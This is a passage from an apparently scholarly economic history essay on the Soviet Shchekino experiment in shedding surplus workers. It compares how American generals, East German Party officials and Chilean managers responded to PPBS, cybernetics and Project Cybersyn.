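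The constitution guaranteed everyone the right to work, and a manager who abolished a job had to help find its holder another one, with nothing in return. According to Kushnirsky, after the 1965 reform higher bodies dictated only one labour figure, the total wage bill, so a manager could in principle choose how many people to employ. But the rules set the factory's bonus fund as a percentage of its wage bill. Managers' salaries also depended on the size of the workforce, so a director who released enough people could move his plant into a lower category and cut his own pay.

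Suppose a workshop has 100 workers who each earn 1,610 roubles a year, the average at Shchekino in 1968. Its wage fund is 161,000 roubles. The manager installs a machine that does the work of ten people, and finds them jobs elsewhere. The next year the ministry approves a staff of 90 and cuts the fund by 16,100 roubles to 144,900, so the remaining workers earn no more than before. If the ministry then raises the output target by 5 percent, the manager needs about 95 people and has 90. He would have done better to install the machine and keep the ten workers without reporting the saving, in which case the ministry's records would have shown no labour saved.

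### New rules for one plant

The experiment began in the second half of 1967. The ministry fixed the plant's wage fund and output targets until the end of 1970, and the plant promised to release 1,000 of its roughly 7,800 employees. It could keep the wages it saved. The head of the workshop that made a saving controlled half of it, and the director controlled the other half. They could use the money to raise an employee's pay by up to 30 percent of the basic rate, but only if the employee had taken on more work or learned another trade. Under these rules, the 90 people in the workshop described above could have shared the 16,100 roubles, which would have raised their pay by 11 percent.

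Twelve commissions searched the plant for surplus workers. In some places ten operators had tended ten machines and spent much of the shift waiting, and the commissions kept six. Repairmen who had fixed only mechanical faults learned to fix electrical ones too. In ammonia production, the laboratory cut chemical analyses from five or six per shift to two or three. The share of workers with output quotas based on a technical study of the job rose from 17 percent before the experiment to 95 percent by 1970.

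By 1980 the plant had released 1,334 manual workers in these ways:

| Source of the saving | Workers released | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Combining jobs, new quotas, more machines per person | 725 | 54% |
| Centralising repair and other auxiliary work | 198 | 15% |
| Reorganising the laboratories | 154 | 12% |
| Mechanising manual work | 71 | 5% |
| Automating processes | 67 | 5% |
| Other measures | 119 | 9% |

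New machines account for only about one in ten of the jobs cut, so the Shchekino experiment is a better test of whether managers would part with workers than of whether they would accept machines. But a manager who gains nothing by releasing workers also has little reason to ask for labour-saving equipment.

### Jobs, output and pay

The plant had released 800 people by the start of 1969 and 1,175 by the end of 1970, more than it had promised. The economists' department was the only one that grew. Between 1966 and 1970 the plant's output doubled and its output per employee rose by about 140 percent. In the first year, the share of staff who quit fell from 17.3 to 10.4 percent, and lost working time fell by half.

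Most of the rise in productivity cannot have come from releasing people. If output had stayed the same, cutting 1,175 of the plant's 7,800 jobs would have raised output per person by about 18 percent. Even that is an overestimate, because the plant moved more than half of those it "released" into other jobs on the site. The rest of the gain came from the doubling of output. The plant had been using its equipment badly, so better organisation probably explains some of this, but it was also installing new equipment, which under the old rules would have required 20 percent more repair staff. The published figures don't separate the two effects.

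The plant still employed far more people than a Western one. A year after the experiment started, it installed a production line similar to those of Dutch and Italian firms. The plans called for 278 operators and technicians, but Shchekino used 806.

The extra pay averaged just under 12 roubles a month, or about 9 percent of the average wage, and only about 40 percent of the staff received any. By the start of 1969 the managers had paid out 39 percent of the wages they had saved. They spent some of the rest on housing, nurseries and holiday facilities.

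Of the first 800 people released, 439 took other posts at the plant and 132 found work nearby, most of them at a new synthetic fibre factory that needed several thousand workers. Another 96 left voluntarily, and the plant made 50 redundant. The rest joined the army, went to study, retired or transferred to other organisations. Of the 515 people released in the first year, seven appealed to the trade union. The Party organisation had given lectures to calm fears, and the personnel office offered people several jobs at similar pay. Even so, workers said that a colleague had "fallen under the experiment", as if under a train.

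### How the ministry took the savings back

The Party's Central Committee praised the experiment in October 1969 and told ministries to spread it. Sixty enterprises had joined by 1970, about 300 by 1972 and 1,200 by the end of 1977, or some 3 percent of the total. A 1979 decree then let any enterprise adopt parts of the scheme, and by the end of 1981 the official count had reached 11,710 enterprises with 21 million workers. Most had adopted only the parts they liked. About 2,000 were using the full scheme early that year. In one study of Russian enterprises, the full scheme freed 50 percent more workers than the partial versions.

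Meanwhile the scheme was failing at Shchekino. Between 1970 and 1975 the ministry "corrected" the plant's wage fund 17 times and removed four million roubles from it. The plant lost the right to carry unspent savings into the next year, and its output targets rose as often as other plants' did. By 1974 productivity had grown 34 percent in the new plan period, but average wages had grown only 7 percent instead of the planned 23. In 1975 the government introduced new basic pay scales, and the plant had to cancel the supplements of 1,700 workers.

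By then the plant had used up most of its slack and needed new equipment to go on improving. The ministry took two years to approve the reconstruction, builders missed their deadlines, and one important workshop closed a month after it reopened. In 1976 the plant missed its targets and cut bonuses. Skilled workers left for nearby factories that demanded less of them.

In the workshop of 100, this would be like the ministry letting the manager keep the 16,100 roubles for three years and then cutting the fund to 144,900. The remaining 90 people would still do the work of 100, but at the old rate of pay. The manager would have no spare workers for a bad month and would be in a less safe position than a neighbour who had never joined the experiment.

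The ministry had practical reasons for acting this way. It answered for the output of a whole industry and could seldom close a bad factory, so it took money from plants that could manage without it and gave it to plants that could not. Some ministries used the savings to pay workers at newly opened factories for which they had budgeted no wages. Ministries also had the same reasons as factory directors to keep surplus workers. The government kept changing their plans in the middle of the year, and if every plant had shed workers as Shchekino did, the industry would have had no reserve with which to respond.

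The central authorities tried to repair the scheme by rewriting its rules, and had done so seven times by 1980. The 1977 version required a plant to base its staffing on standard industry norms before it could join. Many jobs had no such norms, and even the chemical industry expected them to cover only 70 percent of its workers by 1980. The authorities dropped the requirement in 1978. When journalists asked the minister for the chemical industry, Leonid Kostandov, about contradictions in his ministry's instructions, he admitted that he did not fully understand the document and that a reader would need resolutions from five different years to do so. The economist Abel Aganbegyan summed up the plants' experience as "initiative is punishable".

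### Did behaviour follow the rules?

Two factories that left the scheme give better evidence than Shchekino, because they worked under both sets of rules. A plant in Omsk had been 200 workers short, and its productivity was growing by 4 percent a year. After it joined, that rate doubled, and the plant released 2,000 people while raising output. Its ministry ended the experiment there in the mid-1970s. Productivity then rose by only 12 percent in five years, and the plant was soon short of workers again. At an electrical machinery plant in Perm, the number of managers and supervisors fell by 60 during a four-year variant of the scheme. The authorities ended it in 1972, and the number rose by more than 400 over the next four years. Growth slowed across Soviet industry in the later 1970s, which may explain part of what happened in Omsk but not the increase in administrators in Perm.

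Shchekino was also a showcase. Its ministry and the local Party had strong reasons to want it to succeed, newspapers praised it, and the state made its director, Petr Sharov, a Hero of Socialist Labour. Soviet writers denied that it had received special resources. The eight plants that followed it in 1968, several of them in other industries, cut their staffs by about 13 percent on average, so the result did not depend on one favoured site. But the early plants had many vacancies or new workshops to fill, which made it easy to reassign workers. A factory in a town with no other employer would have found this much harder.

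The scheme also rewarded plants that had been wasteful. Within one group of oil refineries in Bashkiria, a badly run plant could release 13.4 percent of its workers and a better one only 4 percent. To offset this, the group's managers pooled 30 percent of the savings and gave the better-run plants more for each gain in productivity. Elsewhere the best factories had little to gain by joining, and the worst were the least likely to try. The early results therefore probably exaggerate what the whole country could have saved.

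Arnot, a Marxist, offers a different explanation. He saw the experiment as an attempt by the leadership to regain control over workers, and he thinks it succeeded because they were afraid of being the next to lose their jobs. He argues that the supplements were too small and went to too few people to explain much, and that there was little in the shops to spend them on. The fall in absenteeism and quitting fits his view. His statistical evidence is weaker. He points out that in the early plants productivity rose most where job cuts were largest, and that its rise was less closely related to pay. But productivity rises by definition when a plant cuts staff and keeps output steady.

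The change in the wage fund explains why directors who had always asked for more workers began to give them up, and why they stopped when ministries took the money back. Fear doesn't explain the directors' behaviour, but it could explain why workers worked harder, so the two accounts are compatible.

### Engineers, directors and ministries

Manual workers were the largest group to lose their posts, but the plant cut a larger share of its engineers and technicians. By 1980 it had released 466 of them, 37 percent of the number it had at the start, compared with 23 percent of the whole staff. Some managers resisted at first, saying they were afraid of missing their targets with fewer people and of taking on too much responsibility. Some must also have known that their own posts were on the list. The plant retrained them and went ahead with the cuts.

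This is weaker evidence against the job-protection explanation than it looks, because the explanation predicts that people will stop resisting once their livelihoods are safe, and most people who lost a post were offered another one nearby. The employment guarantee made it hard to shed surplus workers, but it may also have kept workers from fighting the scheme.

The ministries did most to defeat the experiment, although it did not put their own staffs at risk. The evidence about their motives comes from directors, journalists and economists who wanted the scheme to spread. Writing in *Pravda* and the economic journals, they accused ministry officials of hiding reserves and clinging to an easier life. N. Denisenko, a planner at Gosplan, replied that many plants could not spare anyone, citing a tractor works in Kharkov whose plan required 53 percent more output from the same number of people.

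## Similar disputes in the Pentagon, East Germany and Chile

The Shchekino experiment failed partly because of Soviet ministries' rules for funding wages, which few other countries shared. Other Soviet disputes had closer parallels abroad. In the 1960s and early 1970s, American generals, East German Party officials and Chilean factory managers also faced methods meant to replace some of their judgement with calculation. Their reactions help to show which parts of the Soviet disputes were peculiar to the Soviet system.

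### Generals and economists

Robert McNamara left the presidency of the Ford Motor Company to become Secretary of Defense in January 1961. Until then, the American president had set a limit on military spending, and the Army, Navy and Air Force had each spent its share largely as its officers thought best. The Navy's missile submarines and the Air Force's bombers served much the same purpose, but they appeared in separate budgets and nobody had to choose between them.

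McNamara's comptroller was Charles Hitch, an economist from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. He introduced the planning-programming-budgeting system, or PPBS. His staff grouped weapons by purpose, whichever service owned them, and projected their costs several years ahead. Analysts under another RAND economist, Alain Enthoven, then compared what each weapon would achieve for its cost.

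Pentagon analysts asked what an extra weapon would add, much as a shadow price measures what an extra unit of timber would add. Enthoven and his colleague Wayne Smith gave an example in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). By their estimate, 400 one-megaton warheads landing on the Soviet Union would kill 30 percent of its people and destroy 76 percent of its industry. Doubling that to 800 would raise these figures only to 39 and 77 percent. McNamara used such calculations to argue against buying more missiles. But they did not show how much destruction would deter the Soviet leaders, and a general who wanted to destroy Soviet missiles before launch could accept every figure and still ask for more warheads.

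Senior officers kept their jobs under this system but lost much of their say over which weapons to buy. General Thomas White, a recently retired head of the Air Force, wrote in 1963 that he was "profoundly apprehensive of the pipe-smoking, tree-full-of-owls type" of defence intellectual. He doubted that they were worldly enough to stand up to the enemy.

Officers also objected that analysts could estimate a weapon's cost far better than its value in a war that nobody had fought, and so might favour whatever was cheap. McNamara refused to put the B-70 bomber into production, because missiles could reach the same targets at lower cost and Soviet air defences could probably shoot the bomber down. The Air Force replied that a commander could recall a bomber after take-off, but not a missile. That advantage was real, but a comparison of cost per target did not include it.

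In 1962 McNamara chose General Dynamics's design for a fighter that the Air Force and the Navy would share, though the services' evaluators preferred Boeing's. He expected a common aircraft to save about a billion dollars. The Navy's version became too heavy for aircraft carriers, and its programme ended in 1968. The officers' doubts about the aircraft were sound, like the Gosplan specialist's doubts about the bridges.

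White could publish his contempt for the professors, but a Soviet planner had to put any objection in Marxist terms. American officers therefore left much better evidence that experienced professionals disliked being overruled by people with formulas. Their writings are not evidence that they feared for their standing, because an officer who sincerely thought the analysts incompetent would have written the same things.

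The officers objected to calculation only when a civilian superior used it to refuse their requests. The Air Force had helped to found RAND, and George Dantzig had developed his version of linear programming while working for the Air Force. The officers soon hired analysts of their own, and the Navy set up a systems analysis division in 1966. Soviet agencies behaved in much the same way when they fought each other's computer networks while building their own.

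McNamara left in 1968. The next year a new secretary, Melvin Laird, let the services propose their own forces within spending limits and reduced the civilian analysts to reviewing the proposals. The budgeting system remained, but the officers had recovered much of their influence and had learned to argue in its terms.

### The civilian agencies

In the summer of 1965 President Johnson ordered civilian departments to adopt the Pentagon's system. According to Held's *PPBS comes to Washington* (1966), he called it "revolutionary", and all departments and most agencies first used it for the spending plans they submitted in May 1966. They had to define their main objectives, analyse different ways of reaching them and plan their spending several years ahead.

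This kind of analysis worked best where programmes had the same aim. Analysts at the Department of Health, Education and Welfare estimated that a seat-belt campaign would cost $87 for each death prevented, and a programme against bowel cancer about $43,000. Even this comparison depended on a guess about how many drivers would listen to the campaign. The analysis could not help officials choose between preventing deaths and teaching children to read, just as Soviet planners could not use linear programming to weigh housing against tanks.

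Few agencies had trained analysts, and Congress still gave bureaus money for salaries, buildings and grants. Officials therefore mostly wrote the new programme documents and prepared the real budget separately. Gosplan's staff had treated their optimisation models similarly. In June 1971 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies that they no longer had to submit the documents.

Johnson had left office two and a half years earlier, and losing its patron probably made the system easier to drop, but the Defense Department had lost its patron too and kept the system. A secretary of defense could compare weapons that served the same purpose and give orders to all three services, while the head of a welfare department could not give orders to Congress. Havens (1977), in *Looking Back at PPBS*, blamed a fondness for technical solutions to social policy questions that have no clear and certain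 answers. This explains the civilian failure better than any threat to officials' jobs, since the system mainly gave them more paperwork.

### Cybernetics as the language of the Party

The East German Party followed Moscow, so its case is not an independent test. The East German press denounced cybernetics in the early 1950s, and attitudes began to soften after a magazine translated Ernest Kolman's Soviet defence of the subject in 1955. But East German leaders then went further than the Soviet ones in embracing it. Baker (2011), in *Red Helmsman*, traces the change largely to the philosopher Georg Klaus, a lifelong Communist whom the Nazis had imprisoned for five years. Klaus called cybernetics an "auxiliary science" of Marxism-Leninism and redescribed Marx's account of society as a system of feedback, in which each change produces a response that affects the next.

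The Berlin Wall stopped the flight of workers to the West in 1961 but did not end East Germany's economic crisis. In 1963 Walter Ulbricht, the Party leader, introduced the New Economic System, which drew on the cybernetic idea of a "black box", an object that an observer knows only by its inputs and outputs. An industry's governing body would set targets and incentives for a factory and look at its inputs and output, but leave the work inside to the managers. Officials who had supervised every stage of production would have less to do.

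The reformers hardly concealed this. In 1967 the West German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that one group of young specialists called its modelling computer "the functionary guillotine". The nickname is good evidence of their hopes, but no official is known to have lost his post to the computer. In 1962 an economist from Rostock, an important industrial centre, told a conference that planners there had one computer. Baker reports that junior and middle-ranking factory staff mostly ridiculed cybernetics because few could see what it had to do with production.

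The serious opposition came from Party officials, who objected on doctrinal grounds. Baker thinks they were also defending their power against technicians who might not share their convictions. The CIA had the same idea at the time. Its 1970 paper *The Prussian Heresy*, which described itself as speculative, predicted a possible showdown between "pragmatic technocrats" and the Party's old guard. Both accounts infer the officials' motives mainly from what they stood to lose.

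Kurt Hager, the Party's chief ideologist, set out the official position in November 1971. He accepted cybernetics as applied mathematics and as an aid to running the economy, but said its terms must not replace those of Marxism-Leninism. If they did, he warned, the Party would cease to be Marxist-Leninist. Hager's authority rested on that doctrine, so it is impossible to tell how far he spoke from conviction and how far from self-interest. According to the magazine Cosmonaut, Erich Honecker, who had replaced Ulbricht that May, dismissed cybernetics and systems research as "pseudoscience", the term the Soviet dictionary had used for cybernetics in 1954.

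The timing suggests that politics decided the matter. Reformers in Czechoslovakia had also drawn on cybernetics, and after the Soviet invasion of 1968 the East German leaders cut back their own measures to decentralise the economy. They abandoned the reform programme in December 1970, five months before Ulbricht fell. *Ulbricht's Grand Design* describes him as the chief advocate of obstructing détente between the Soviet Union and West Germany, and says the Soviet authorities quite possibly instigated his removal. Cybernetics thus lost its patron during a quarrel over foreign policy, after the reform it had inspired was over, and nobody ever established whether the models improved the plans.

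Klaus and the other philosophers of cybernetics lost influence to ideologists like Hager, but the computer specialists did rather well. From the later 1970s Honecker's government spent heavily on microelectronics, hoping to raise efficiency without reforming institutions. Günter Mittag, who had explained in the Party's journal in 1967 how cybernetics applied to the economy, ran the economy for most of the period until 1989. East German officials, like the Soviet ministries, could accept computers that left existing offices in charge.

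Baker also argues that the crackdown on cybernetics and other reforms helped bring down East Germany and the Soviet Union. This claim seems too strong, since he has little evidence that the cybernetic methods made factories run better.

### Telex machines in Chile

While Hager was attacking cybernetics in Berlin, the British management consultant Stafford Beer was in Santiago explaining it to Salvador Allende, Chile's elected socialist president. Allende's government had nationalised the largest mines and 68 other private companies by the end of 1971, and it often divided the managers' posts among the coalition parties by quota, regardless of talent. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at Corfo, the state development agency, had asked Beer to help run these firms. Medina (2014) tells the story in *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación*, using interviews with the participants and letters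 from the time.

The project, Cybersyn, had four parts. A telex network linked the firms to Santiago, and a program called Cyberstride checked their figures for signs of trouble. A simulator was supposed to test economic policies in advance, and officials were to make decisions in an operations room with seven armchairs and screens on the walls. According to Schäfer's *Projekt Cybernetic Synergy*, the network grew to about 500 telex machines. The team had the use of only one large computer. When jobs on an IBM machine took more than 48 hours, the team moved them to a less busy machine.

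Engineers visited each plant, drew a diagram of its production and chose about five figures for it to report daily. Suppose a mill usually spins between 95 and 105 tonnes of yarn a day. If it reported 80, the program would alert only the manager. If he didn't fix the problem within a set time, say three days, the program would inform the committee for his industry, and after that Corfo's senior managers. Beer called the choice of these intervals "designing freedom". The computer would therefore take over one of a manager's most useful decisions, which was when to tell his superiors that something was wrong.

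In practice, managers had less protection than Beer intended. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled that his office sent the results straight to Corfo's control room without alerting the managers first. Soviet directors avoided systems that would expose them in this way.

Few Chilean managers openly resisted. Some joined because they got a free telex machine, and even owners of private firms asked for one. The staff had to keep reminding managers to send their figures. In April 1973 Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories, wrote to Beer that he had not seen a single manager "really motivated by the central idea". He wrote that managers accepted the work in so far as it made traditional management more efficient. Soviet directors had similarly used their computers for accounting, though they also had bonuses and future targets to protect.

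Allende wanted workers to help run Cybersyn. The engineers had orders to build their models with workers' committees, but they often talked only to management or condescended to the workers, and most workers never learned that the system existed. Mademsa, a maker of electrical equipment, was an exception. Its employees used the production figures to argue for bonuses and encourage collective effort. Work on Cybersyn at Mademsa stopped when the state-appointed manager who had supported it left.

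### The strike and the coup

In October 1972 an association of 40,000 truck owners went on strike against the government's plans for a state transport company, and shopkeepers and professional groups joined them. Flores set up an emergency centre that received about 2,000 telex messages a day from across the country. Gustavo Silva, who was responsible for energy at Corfo, recalled that the telex network let the government coordinate about 200 loyal trucks and limit the shortages.

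This was the project's greatest success, but it owed little to cybernetic theory. The government had previously used the core of the telex network to track satellites. The operations room was not ready until December, and officials needed quick messages more than statistical warnings. ARPANET's users also turned out to value messages most. The network did not save the government by itself, since Allende also had to bring three senior officers into his cabinet.

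After the strike, Corfo could send the president a daily report based on figures a few days old, whereas economic statistics had previously taken six months. By May 1973 the system covered 26.7 percent of the nationalised firms, and these earned half of the sector's revenue. But its production figures were of little help against inflation, hoarding or the black market. Flores became economy minister partly because of his success during the strike. He then decided that technology could do only a little to save Chile, and left the project to others.

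The strongest public objection was about surveillance. One Chilean magazine called the system "Mr. Beer's Big Brother", and a right-wing one warned that the government was controlling people by computer. British journals also criticised it as too centralised. Brazil's military government and South Africa's apartheid government invited Beer to build similar systems, which gave some support to the concern that such systems would appeal to repressive governments.

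On 8 September 1973 Allende asked for the operations room to be moved to the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces overthrew him, and he died in the palace. Officers tried and failed to understand the system, then dismantled the room. Managers' indifference had already limited what Cybersyn could do, but the coup ended it. Nobody can know whether it would have improved the economy in peacetime.

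### What the comparison leaves out

These disputes are well known because each had a powerful patron and a conspicuous end. Historians write less about a payroll program that an office adopted without argument, so the three cases probably make new methods look more dependent on patrons than they are. All three also began with someone at or near the top of government, so they don't show how such a method fares when junior staff introduce it.

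None of these machines or methods could do all the work of the people who resisted or ignored them. Enthoven's analysts could not command a fleet, and no East German computer could run a ministry. These cases therefore cannot show whether generals or Party officials would have fought harder against machines or methods that could replace them.

The tasks also differed too much to compare the countries fairly. American analysts were choosing weapons, East German ideologists were defending a philosophy, and Chilean engineers were collecting production figures during an economic crisis. A fairer test would compare one ordinary task, such as stock control, in similar factories across several countries, including some where managers' bonuses did not depend on hiding how much the factory could make.
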